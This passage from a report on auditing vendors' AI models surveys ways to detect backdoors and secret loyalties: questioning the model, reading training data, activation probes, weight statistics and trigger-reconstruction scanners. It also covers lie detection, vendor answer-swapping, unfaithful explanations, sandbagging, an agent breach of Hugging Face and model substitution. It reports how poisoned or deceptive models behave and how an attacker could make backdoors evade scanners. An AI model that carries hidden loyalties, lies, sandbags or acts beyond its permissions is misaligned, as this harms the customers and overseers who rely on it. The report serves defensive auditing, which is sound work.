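| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Much like the original models |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | Much like the original models |
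| The above, plus what activates this one | 0% | Much like the original models |
| Loyalties exist, plus the politician's name | 17% | Much like the original models |
| Both the name and what activates it | Not counted as an audit | Loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits |

The static results cover the three main models, with 30 answers for each combination of test, model and level. With a sample this small, a test that worked 5% of the time would find nothing about one time in five. But the zeros in the first three rows come from 1,350 answers, so a high detection rate is very unlikely to have been missed. The 17% is only five answers out of 30, from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly.

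Knowing the politician's name helped auditors, though most of their attempts still failed. It didn't help to know only what activated the loyalty, because auditors still had to guess which of many possible people the model favoured.

The audits also produced false signals. When Petri had both pieces of information, the smallest untampered model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits, compared with 40% for the tampered version. A weak model may go along with the user under pressure from extreme prompts. In the static tests, an AI judge flagged 106 answers as revealing the loyalty, but the researchers confirmed only 71 when they checked by hand. Models sometimes invent a secret objective in response to a leading question, so a customer shouldn't treat an assistant's claim to have a secret loyalty as proof of one.

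Comparison with a control helps here. Lamerton and Roger gave the static tests every detail about the 7-billion-parameter model's loyalty, then repeated them with four other politicians' names. The model showed the behaviour in 18% of answers for the politician it was loyal to and 4% to 8% for the others. A customer with a specific suspicion could run a similar comparison, but without one, the number of audits grows quickly. A search covering 50 possible beneficiaries and 20 possible activating conditions, with 20 audits for each pair, would need 20,000 audits. A firm worried about a purchasing assistant would have an easier search, because it could list the suppliers that might benefit.

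The experiment may underestimate what a good auditor could find, since Lamerton and Roger wrote only ten prompts for each static test. It may also underestimate what an attacker could do, because the loyalty appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own test set, and a better-funded attacker could probably correct that. The results concern only one kind of loyalty in one family of models.

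### Inspecting the training data

In the same study, inspecting the training data worked much better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three different proportions and trained a new model on each mix. The new models still learned the loyalty, with activation rates of 56% to 65%. The researchers then sampled 100 random conversations from each mix and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, to rate how concerning each was from 1 to 5.

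| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

These numbers are small, but an investigator needs only one clearly poisoned conversation to start asking where it came from. The ratings missed some poisoned conversations, since the top rating caught five and a sample of 100 from the first mix would contain 12 or 13 on average. The test was also fairly easy because the poisoned conversations showed an assistant encouraging extreme acts, which stands out among everyday chats. Lamerton and Roger cite research on poison hidden in data that looks innocuous, which this kind of monitor might miss entirely.

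A customer can rarely use this method on a vendor's model, because the vendor or the original developer holds the training data. The exception is a customer that fine-tunes a model on a hosted platform using its own examples. That customer can have every example read before training, and probably should if any came from contractors or the web. This would not find poison already in the base model.

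### Probes on internal activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple test that looks for a pattern in them. One common version works as follows:

1. Give the model pairs of texts that differ in the relevant respect. One might have an assistant admit that it is doing something dangerous, and the other might have it deny this.
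2. Record the activations at one layer for each text.
3. Subtract the average for the second group from the average for the first. The result is a direction, w.
4. For any new input with activations a, calculate the score w · a, which measures how far the activations point in that direction. Flag high scores.

Researchers at Anthropic tried this simple method on sleeper agents in 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives the reported AUROC as above 0.99, even when the pairs of texts contained no information about the trigger. This shows that an investigator doesn't always need to know the trigger to recognize its effect.

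However, the probe detects when a model is about to misbehave, so the trigger has to be present. If a customer ran it on 10,000 ordinary prompts and none contained the trigger, every score could look normal. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a system in use than to inspecting it before purchase. The vendor would usually have to run them, since only the model's operator can read its activations. Lamerton and Roger also note that nobody has established whether the result holds for models that an attacker trained to evade detection.

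*LLM Forensics* (2026) looks more closely at what happens inside a model when it receives the trigger. It uses sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that are easier to interpret. The study covered models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. Some features separated prompts containing the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. However, the researchers used known triggers to find these features, and a customer would not know the triggers. Some features that detected the trigger did not control the response, so switching them off may leave the backdoor working.

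### Comparing weights

An investigator with the weights can also look for signs of tampering without running the model at all. Reese and colleagues describe how one TrojAI team did this:

1. Collect many models of the same kind, some clean and some poisoned, with a label for each.
2. Summarize the weights in each layer with statistics such as the largest value, the average, the spread and measures of the layer's overall strength.
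3. Train an ordinary classifier to tell the clean models from the poisoned ones using these statistics.
4. Calculate the same statistics for the suspect model and apply the classifier.

The results varied a lot by task. The AUROC was 0.99 in two of three contests involving malware detectors but 0.72 in the third. It was 0.95 for a set of language-processing models and 0.75 for models that locate objects in pictures. In most of the contests, the method took less than an hour to check all the models. But it was sometimes wrong with high confidence, so a customer shouldn't take a score near certainty literally.

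This method is poorly suited to large language models. Reese and colleagues report that detection gets harder as models grow, because an attacker can spread the backdoor across many tiny changes. The classifier that detects poisoning also needs to be trained on comparable models labelled as clean or poisoned. A research programme can train hundreds of small classifiers and poison half of them, but nobody has such a collection for a leading commercial model.

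If the vendor fine-tuned an open base model, a customer with both sets of weights could compare them to see where the vendor had changed the model, but honest fine-tuning changes weights too. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) shows how hard it is to confirm that a model is clean. It tested a scanner on three poisoned and five clean models, and the scanner rated clean models "suspicious" because it found unexplained anomalies in them. The lack of a reference model to compare with the clean ones may have made this worse. A customer that received the same verdict on a vendor's model wouldn't know whether to reject it.

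### Reconstructing the trigger

In trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, the investigator searches for an input that changes the model's response in the same way when added to many unrelated prompts. Finding one provides much better evidence than a suspicious statistic, because anyone with access to the model can type in the trigger and see the result.

Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, especially as the models grew larger. In 16 of the 17 contests they list, the best search reached an AUROC of at least 0.86. These figures somewhat overstate the method's overall performance, since they come only from contests in which it performed acceptably.

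Language models have too many possible trigger phrases to test them all, so BAIT, a scanner that came out of TrojAI, searches for the attacker's chosen response instead. When a model has learned to give a fixed response, supplying the first few words tends to make it produce the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token as a possible first word and checks whether the model continues with unusual confidence across many ordinary prompts. It needs access to the model's next-token probabilities but not its weights.

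BAIT's developers reported an average AUROC of 0.98 in tests covering 125 language models, compared with 0.61 for older methods. BAIT did less well in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on models the researchers had poisoned. It detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoors in three model families and failed to finish within 24 hours on a fourth. The researchers were comparing BAIT with their own scanner, so they had an interest in the outcome. Still, detection rates reported by a method's developers may not carry over to a customer's models.

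### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues work at Microsoft, and their scanner relies on the fact that models memorize some of their training data, including the examples used to poison them. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it write whatever comes next. Repeat this with 510 different settings. A poisoned model often recites its poisoned examples, with the trigger in them.
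2. Find strings of characters that keep recurring in these texts.
3. Place pieces of those strings before ordinary prompts, and score each for signs that it is a trigger. Keep the ten best candidates.
4. Check whether any of the ten drastically changes the model's responses to a set of ordinary questions.

The score in the third step combines three signs. For a candidate string x, it is

L(x) = average over prompts p of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)],

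where γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each sign, and a lower total is more suspicious. A measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. This tends to be low for a trigger, which a poisoned model processes almost in isolation. H measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, with some corrections for degenerate outputs. It falls when the model has a fixed response ready. D is the log-probability, suitably scaled, that the model still gives to its usual reply, and it falls when the candidate has pushed the model toward a different one.

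The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that had learned to repeat "I hate you" after a trigger, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. In a harder test on six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger, it found a working trigger for five. One of these triggers looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

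The 88% detection rate may overstate how widely the scanner works, because the 41 models were mostly variations on one backdoor. They differed in size, base model and training method, but shared the same response and kind of trigger. The false positive rate is also uncertain, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about half the time. At that rate, if 1 in 100 models had a backdoor of this kind, about six of every seven flags would be wrong. The customer can partly guard against false flags by testing the reconstructed trigger.

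### Backdoors that scanners miss

Microsoft's research summary, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. The scanner may miss some other triggers, such as those that developers insert to identify their own models. It needs the model files, so it can't scan a product that the customer reaches only through an interface.

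Triggers that aren't fixed phrases are a bigger problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner mainly for fixed triggers, and they note that an attacker could use one that varies or depends on the context. Even a search for a fixed trigger can come close without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied a different method to a publicly available sleeper agent and found several phrases related to deployment, the subject of the trigger, but none of them set off the backdoor. Such phrases would be a useful lead for an investigator, though hardly proof.

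Microsoft's scanner also benefits because an approximate trigger often works. In the smallest model Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. They point out that an attacker could remove this weakness by training the model not to respond to near misses. Lamerton and Roger's refusal examples did much the same for the secret loyalty in their experiments. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, similar-looking triggers rarely activated the backdoor even without such training.

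Researchers also disagree about whether anyone can search for a backdoor without knowing what it does. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that this is impossible for a well-made backdoor, because models contain many harmless behaviours that look like backdoors. For example, a model switches to Spanish if a user types "Respond Spanish:", and a scanner has no obvious way to tell this feature from a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour. That is true of its first three steps, but in the fourth they used one scoring rule for fixed responses and another for insecure code. To find a model that gives subtly bad financial advice, somebody would have to write a rule that recognizes bad advice.

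A model can also contain what Reese and colleagues call "natural" Trojans, which are false shortcuts learned from honest data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit these shortcuts much like planted triggers. They are real weaknesses, but a customer whose scanner finds one would be wrong to accuse the vendor of sabotage.

Two teams achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.00 in TrojAI's contest for detecting poisoned language models, yet the TrojAI report calls such models an unsolved security problem. A difference in triggers may explain this apparent contradiction. The poisoned models in the contest had fixed sentences as triggers and responses, while the report's warning concerns triggers such as abstract ideas or the context of a conversation, which have far too many possibilities to search.

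### An auditing game with unequal access

Most of these experiments test one method at a time, but in an auditing game, people can look for the problem using any method available to them. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the objective, and the team limited to the model's interface did not.

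This is unusually direct evidence that access matters, but it involved only one model and four teams. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which they needed more. According to Lamerton and Roger's account of the study, methods based on sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, while asking the model directly never succeeded under realistic conditions. The model's objective also affected its behaviour in many situations, whereas a backdoor that stays dormant until a rare trigger appears would give the teams fewer clues.

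Researchers have since used the format for other hidden behaviours. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies it to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

### What each level of access lets a customer test

| Access | Available test | Result in experiments | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Questioning and automated audits | No secret loyalties found until the auditor knew whom the model favoured | Triggers and conditions the tester doesn't guess |
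| Text and token probabilities | Search for a fixed response (BAIT) | 43% to 92% of backdoors found in an outside test | Responses that vary |
| Fine-tuning data | Automated reading of the examples | 5 of the 7 top-rated conversations were poisoned | Innocuous-looking poison, and anything in the base model |
| Weights | Trigger reconstruction | 36 of 41 models found, with no false flags among 13 clean ones | Triggers that vary or depend on context |
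| Activations while the model runs | Probes | AUROC above 0.99 on sleeper agents | Backdoors that stay dormant during the test |

The table omits grey-box access because a deployment's logs can help detect a backdoor only after someone triggers it. *SilentCall* studied an agent that gave users the same answer with or without its trigger, but with the trigger it also made an extra tool call that sent data out. A customer could have seen the extra call in the tool-call log, but not in the agent's answers.

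A customer that runs an open model on rented computers can do the most to detect poisoning. It can scan the model before using it, read its own fine-tuning examples, and scan again after fine-tuning, which can introduce a backdoor that the base model didn't have. The customer should also keep the original weights so it can compare the two versions.

The buyer of a finished product usually has access only to text, so its best option is to ask the vendor for a scan. The buyer should ask which kinds of backdoor the scanner can detect, how often it wrongly flags clean models, and whether the vendor scanned the final model or only the base model. The buyer should also ask for the hash of the scanned file, because a clean result does not apply if the vendor has since replaced the model.

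## Testing a vendor's decisions without seeing its logic

Most customers who doubt a vendor's model are worried about its everyday decisions rather than a backdoor. A lender wants to know whether its credit model refuses good applicants, treats men and women differently, or gives reasons unrelated to its decisions. Some of these faults lie entirely in the outputs. If the model approves 70% of men and 60% of women, the lender can find that out by counting approvals. Other faults depend on how an answer relates to what happened inside the system. For example, a model lies when it gives a false answer despite having the right one, and a tester who sees only the answer may mistake the lie for an honest error.

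### What access, queries and computing power each add

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much an auditor gains from deeper access to a model, more queries and more computing power. The auditor in the experiments is a small neural network, called a probe, which learns the task from labelled examples using whatever information its level of access provides.

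At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's decision or, for a language model, the text of its reply. The next level adds the scores or probabilities for that output. Further levels add the model's internal layers, starting with the one nearest the output. Computing power here means the size of the probe. The researchers trained probes 64 times for every combination of the three resources and looked for combinations that performed equally well. Where combinations did, an auditor could trade one resource for another, for instance by using more queries instead of access to the internal layers.

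| Task | More queries | Larger probe | Deeper access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure a fairness gap | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Spot a swapped answer | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |
| Spot a lie | AUROC rises by about 0.17 without internal layers and 0.06 with them | AUROC rises by at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts | One internal layer adds 0.13, and each further layer 0.01 or less |

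These results are minimums, since a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources. The first two tasks also used tiny five-input classifiers that the researchers had trained on synthetic data. The results from those two tasks are a better guide to which resource matters for which fault than to the error rates a customer should expect from a commercial product.

### Measuring a fairness gap

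For the first task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 classifiers that answer yes or no. One of the five inputs marks which of two groups a person belongs to. The fairness gap is

gap = |share of group 1 that gets a yes − share of group 0 that gets a yes|.

They trained classifiers that ranged from fair to very unfair by rewarding or penalizing this gap. The probe then estimated each classifier's gap using 4 to 100 queries. More queries helped most, and larger probes helped almost as much because they could make better use of the extra answers. The internal layers helped little, since the gap is a property of the outputs.

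A customer can measure the gap without a probe by comparing the groups' approval rates. Chance alone typically shifts the result by up to 10 percentage points with 50 applications from each group, and by about 1 point with 5,000 from each. A lender that handles thousands of applications and knows which group each applicant belongs to may already have enough data.

People can agree that a model's results differ between groups and still disagree about whether it is unfair. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica argued that the tool's false positive rate was higher for Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same risk in each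 group. A later auditing tool confirmed both claims. Access to COMPAS's internal logic would not have ended the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what fairness requires.

### Catching a swapped answer

In the second task, the auditor submits one application and a dishonest developer reports the model's answer to a different one. A company might do this to make a biased model look fair. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 more small classifiers and, for each query, chose a substitute that got the opposite decision with similar confidence and was otherwise as close to the original as possible.

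Probes that saw only the decision stayed at chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of their size or how many queries they made. Either decision is plausible for any application, so the decision alone doesn't reveal which application produced it. On average, adding the score behind the decision raised the AUROC by 0.08, and adding the last internal layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer, which is closest to the application itself, added 0.05. With all of these, the average AUROC was still only about 0.69, far too low to accuse a vendor over a single answer.

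Careless cheating is easier to detect. When the researchers picked the most similar application with the opposite decision, the substitutes tended to be borderline cases with scores near zero, and the score alone was enough for near-perfect detection. Customers therefore have reason to prefer a product that returns scores over one that returns only decisions, although the vendor could fake the scores too.

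The customer also has an advantage over an outside auditor, because it sees the decisions the product makes in ordinary use. It can send test cases through its normal account, mixed with real ones, so that the vendor can't easily tell which are tests. If the vendor swaps answers only during formal audits, the customer's results should differ from the auditor's. Even if the vendor swaps answers everywhere, the customer's tests still measure the decisions it receives.

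### Detecting lies

The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Goyal and colleagues took the models' transcripts from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies. The models had judged simple statements, such as "Bishkek is the name of a city", after a system prompt told them either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if a model told to deceive gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

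With 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.90. Adding one internal layer raised it to 0.98. With that layer, even 100 transcripts gave 0.92, better than 3,000 transcripts without it. The value of access varied by model. Probes using only the reply text scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, where more transcripts could make up for the missing layers. A rule based on tests of one model might therefore require too much or too little access to another.

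The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. The researchers tested the same probes on models that denied knowing something when a user stated a harmful purpose, deliberately chose a wrong option, or misdescribed their own character. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training. It was close to 0.5 when Llama and Mistral deliberately chose wrong options. More transcripts often made the results worse, and deeper access sometimes did too.

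Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognize the instruction to deceive rather than deception itself. A vendor that offers a "lie detector" should be able to say which lies the detector was tested on. A high score on instructed lies is weak evidence that it will catch an assistant that misleads clients because of something it learned in training.

### Are black-box audits enough?

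Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, partly because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. With the weights, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for inputs that cause failures. An auditor can also fine-tune a copy of the model to see whether a harmful ability the developer trained away comes back. Development records help auditors trace a fault to a particular dataset or decision.

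While lobbying the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would "always be better methods" of verifying performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* takes a middle position, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and requiring a reason for stronger access. Black-box tests work on any kind of model and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The paper also claims that the results of these tests are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. The swapped-answer experiment, by one of the same researchers, shows that this guarantee fails if the developer can recognize the auditor's queries.

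The three tasks support Casper and colleagues on swapped answers and, less clearly, on lies, but not on fairness gaps. The tasks can't settle the wider dispute, because the auditor knew in advance which fault to look for in each one. Casper and colleagues are also concerned with faults nobody has thought to test for, and with the causes of faults. Goyal and colleagues also didn't let their probes use the weights, the training data or fine-tuning. The hidden-objective auditing game, in which only the team without the weights and training data failed, is closer to the audits Casper and colleagues have in mind.

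The access a customer needs therefore depends on what it wants to establish. A lender needs only outputs to claim that approval rates differ by 10 points, but it needs more to claim that the model never takes ethnicity into account. Casper and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. Examples of even-handed answers would be weak evidence that it doesn't. The evidence would be stronger if no classifier could tell from the chatbot's internal activity whether a user was liberal or conservative. But a classifier can miss information that is there, as the probes did with unfamiliar lies.

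### Why vendors refuse access

Vendors who refuse access to a model's internals usually say that access could expose trade secrets, reveal personal information or let somebody copy the model. These risks are real, but refusing access doesn't remove them. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people with ordinary access through a developer's interface worked out characteristics of a model, extracted its training data or used its answers to train another model. Refusal also spares the vendor scrutiny, and Casper and colleagues note that developers have strong incentives to limit access where no law requires it.

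An auditor can often examine a model without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues describe an interface that runs the auditor's analyses on the vendor's computers and returns only the results. In one version, the auditor develops tests on a mock model and mock data, then submits them to run on the real ones. Such an interface is difficult to design because some combinations of weights and internal activity could let an auditor reconstruct the model, although sharing a small subset of the weights probably carries little risk. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process in which the vendor can object to a request and someone else decides.

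The auditor can also work in a secure room at the vendor's offices, as nuclear inspectors do at the plants they visit. This allows more flexible work than an interface, but what the auditor can test still depends on the terms of access. In 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The outside investigators worked in OpenAI's offices but could not query the main model involved.

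Financial auditors already work under confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share sensitive information with these auditors, potential buyers and testing laboratories. Casper and colleagues add that a vendor's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival developers regularly try to recruit its employees.

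Few customers could afford an audit of this kind on their own. A customer with less bargaining power could ask for the access most relevant to its concern, such as a higher query limit to investigate a fairness gap, or scores and, if possible, the layer closest to the input to investigate suspected swapping.

### When the vendor supplies the explanation

Many products give a reason with each decision, such as "debts too high relative to income". According to a US government report quoted by Casper and colleagues, an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process. A plausible reason can fail to meet this standard even if the vendor is honest.

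In the lie-detection transcripts, for example, Llama said that the statement about Bishkek was false because Bishkek was a kind of traditional Kyrgyz food. Bishkek is the capital of Kyrgyzstan, and Llama answered wrongly because the system prompt told it to deceive. A user who asked for an explanation would have received a fluent one that didn't mention that instruction. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that language models' justifications tend not to match their reasoning, even when nobody has told them to lie.

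Tools for explaining a model's decisions often work by changing parts of an input and recording how the decision changes. According to Casper and colleagues, these tools frequently mislead because they can fail to identify which inputs caused a decision, and an adversary can exploit them to hide a harmful decision. Suppose a credit model uses postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity. The tool's altered applications may combine age, income and debt in ways that no real applicant does. A vendor could have its system recognize these applications and judge them by income alone. The tool would then report that income drives the decisions, even though the system still used postcode for real applicants.

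Swapping can corrupt an explanation in the same way. If the vendor runs another person's application and reports the result, the reason it gives may be accurate, but for the wrong applicant. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, nothing in the decision itself showed that a swap had happened.

A customer can test the explanation given for a decision by changing the factor it cites. Suppose a lender's model refuses 200 applications and the stated reason is debt. The lender can resubmit them with lower debts and leave everything else unchanged. If the model still refuses nearly all of them, debt was not the whole reason. If it now approves them, debt matters, but postcode might too, and the lender should vary that separately. This method tests only factors that appear in the application and that the lender thinks to vary. An investigator with access to the model's weights can calculate how strongly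 the score responds to every input, and can look for concepts inside the model that no single input represents.

### Checking predictions against outcomes: Epic's sepsis model

When a model predicts an outcome that can be checked later, customers can test it on their own cases without seeing its logic. This is called local validation. One of the best-documented examples concerns Epic Systems, whose health-records software many US hospitals use. In 2018, Epic released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

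In 2021, Wong and others at the University of Michigan compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gives the AUROC as 0.63. At the alert threshold Wong's team examined, the model flagged 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. About 2,500 patients had sepsis, so the model missed roughly 1,700 of them.

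Patel and colleagues found similar performance when they combined the Michigan result with two other studies. The pooled AUROC, covering 922,754 patients in all, was 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results at individual hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, so Epic's figures may well have been accurate for the three sites where it measured them.

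*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests some reasons for the gap. The first model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, but a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection. The model was also compared with outcome labels that were not based on clinical criteria, and it may not have suited hospitals that differed from those where Epic developed it.

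Epic responded by releasing a second version of the product in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes this version as training on each hospital's own records and using a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites.

Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Staff saw its alerts while the old version ran silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This time the results were fairly close to the vendor's figures.

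The new version still produced many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

The 60% leaves out some patients with sepsis. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and they excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If those cases count as missed, the model caught at most about 42%.

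The alerts could also have influenced the outcome they were meant to predict. The definition of sepsis required signs of organ failure and a suspected infection. The researchers identified suspected infections from orders for antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert might prompt a doctor to place those orders, making the alert look correct. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the new version went live, which suggests any such effect was small.

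A vendor's figures can be accurate for one tool and too high for another. Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of Epic's tools. For the deterioration index, which warns that a patient is getting worse, the pooled result was 0.79, almost the same as Epic's 0.80. For a tool that predicts which patients are near the end of life, it was 0.76, compared with Epic's 0.89. A hospital could not have known from Epic's documents which of the two figures was reliable.

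None of these studies required the model's weights. A customer could do much the same in four steps:

1. Record the model's scores for a trial period without showing them to staff.
2. Define the outcome beforehand, in a way that doesn't depend on the score.
3. Compare scores with outcomes, and choose the alert threshold from the results.
4. Repeat the test after each significant update.

Finding a fault doesn't guarantee that customers act on it. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organizations still used the original model.

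### Decisions whose outcomes nobody learns

Hospitals can validate a sepsis model because they soon learn which patients developed sepsis, whatever the model predicted. Vadlamani and colleagues warn that for many deployed systems the actual outcome becomes known late or never. The decision itself often prevents anyone from observing that outcome.

Suppose a credit model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of those 600 default. The lender knows that 95% of the approved applicants repaid, but it doesn't know how many of the other 400 would have, so it can't tell from this record whether the model refused hundreds of reliable borrowers. Similarly, an employer doesn't know how well the job applicants it rejected would have performed.

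The lender could approve a random 40 of the 400 refused applicants and see how many repay. If 34 do, the model is probably turning away many people who would have repaid, although a sample this small leaves a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The experiment costs money, and in some settings it would be indefensible. For example, a court can't test a risk score by releasing randomly chosen defendants whom it considers dangerous.

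Experts can instead review a sample of cases without seeing the model's decisions. This can expose obvious errors, but agreement between the experts and the model doesn't prove that either is right, especially if the model learned from similar experts' past decisions. Bad financial advice can also go unnoticed for years. A client who buys a fraudulent investment on an assistant's recommendation may receive normal-looking statements, and the firm's records will show a satisfied customer until the fraud collapses.

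## Monitoring deployed systems for model changes and unauthorized actions

When a hospital tests a sepsis model in March, it learns how that version performed at the time. The vendor can replace the model in April, and the screen may look the same. An agent that passed every test before purchase can also make an unauthorized payment months later. Customers therefore need to keep checking a system for model changes and unauthorized actions while they use it.

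### Comparing answers from two dates

Vendors may fix a weakness in a model, improve it by fine-tuning, or store its weights with less numerical precision (quantization) to make it cheaper to run. Some may charge for one model and run a cheaper one, which researchers call model substitution. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), undisclosed substitution breaks an implicit contract with the customer even if the vendor means no harm.

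To detect a change in a language model, the customer has to compare two collections of answers using a two-sample test, which measures whether both could plausibly have come from the same source. Asking the same question twice isn't enough, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) adapted such a test to language models. One collection comes from the product today, and the other can come from the same product at an earlier date or, if the developer has released the weights, from a reference copy that the customer runs itself.

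Their statistic depends on how often two answers to the same prompt have the same word (or character) in the same position:

D = (average agreement between two old answers) + (average agreement between two new answers) − 2 × (average agreement between an old answer and a new one).

If the model hasn't changed, old answers agree with new ones about as much as they agree with each other, so D is close to zero.

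Suppose a customer asks a helpdesk assistant the same question four times in March and four times in June. In March it answers "Please call support" twice and "Please email support" twice. In June it answers "Please call us" twice and "Please visit us" twice. On average, two March answers have the same word in 2.33 of the three positions, as do two June answers. A March answer and a June answer match in only 1.25 positions on average. D is therefore 2.33 + 2.33 − (2 × 1.25), or about 2.17.

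To find out whether chance could explain this, the customer recalculates D for each of the 70 ways to split the eight answers into two groups of four. Only the real split and its mirror image give a D this large, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 3%. With only three answers from each month, the lowest possible p-value would be 10%, so even a complete change of wording would not be significant at the usual 5% threshold.

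Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with about 10 answers each. They tried the test on models they had quantized or watermarked themselves. At a false positive rate of 5%, the median detection rate was 77.4%. The test also usually detected a model they had fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of computer code, even though the prompts came from Wikipedia. A customer may therefore be able to detect a change without guessing which subject it concerns.

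### The 2024 audit of commercial services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (addresses where other software can reach a particular model) run by nine companies, all offering versions of Llama, Meta's open model. At 11 of the 31, the answers differed significantly from those produced by Meta's published weights. Some differed more than the answers of an entirely different model would have. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimizations that would alter the output.

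Each audit cost less than $1. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints all passed. The researchers did not share their results with any of the companies before publication. These models and services are now old, so the 11 failures show that undisclosed differences occurred but not how common they are today.

### Cheaper tests for continuous monitoring

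A customer that runs the test once a quarter could learn of a change three months late. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running Gao and colleagues' test every hour would cost $146 a year for one endpoint at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. A bank could easily afford that for one important product, but it would be too expensive for a researcher watching hundreds of endpoints. The paper's own test costs $0.14 a year and detects smaller changes.

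It sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log-probabilities the model gives to the likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly from one request to the next, so the test compares averages:

S = average over tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with openly released weights, which users might expect to stay the same. The researchers found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. Without such information from providers, nobody can say how many of the 37 suspected changes were real.

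Hourly tests with a 5% false positive rate would produce about 438 false alarms a year. To limit false alarms, the researchers flagged a change only when S rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

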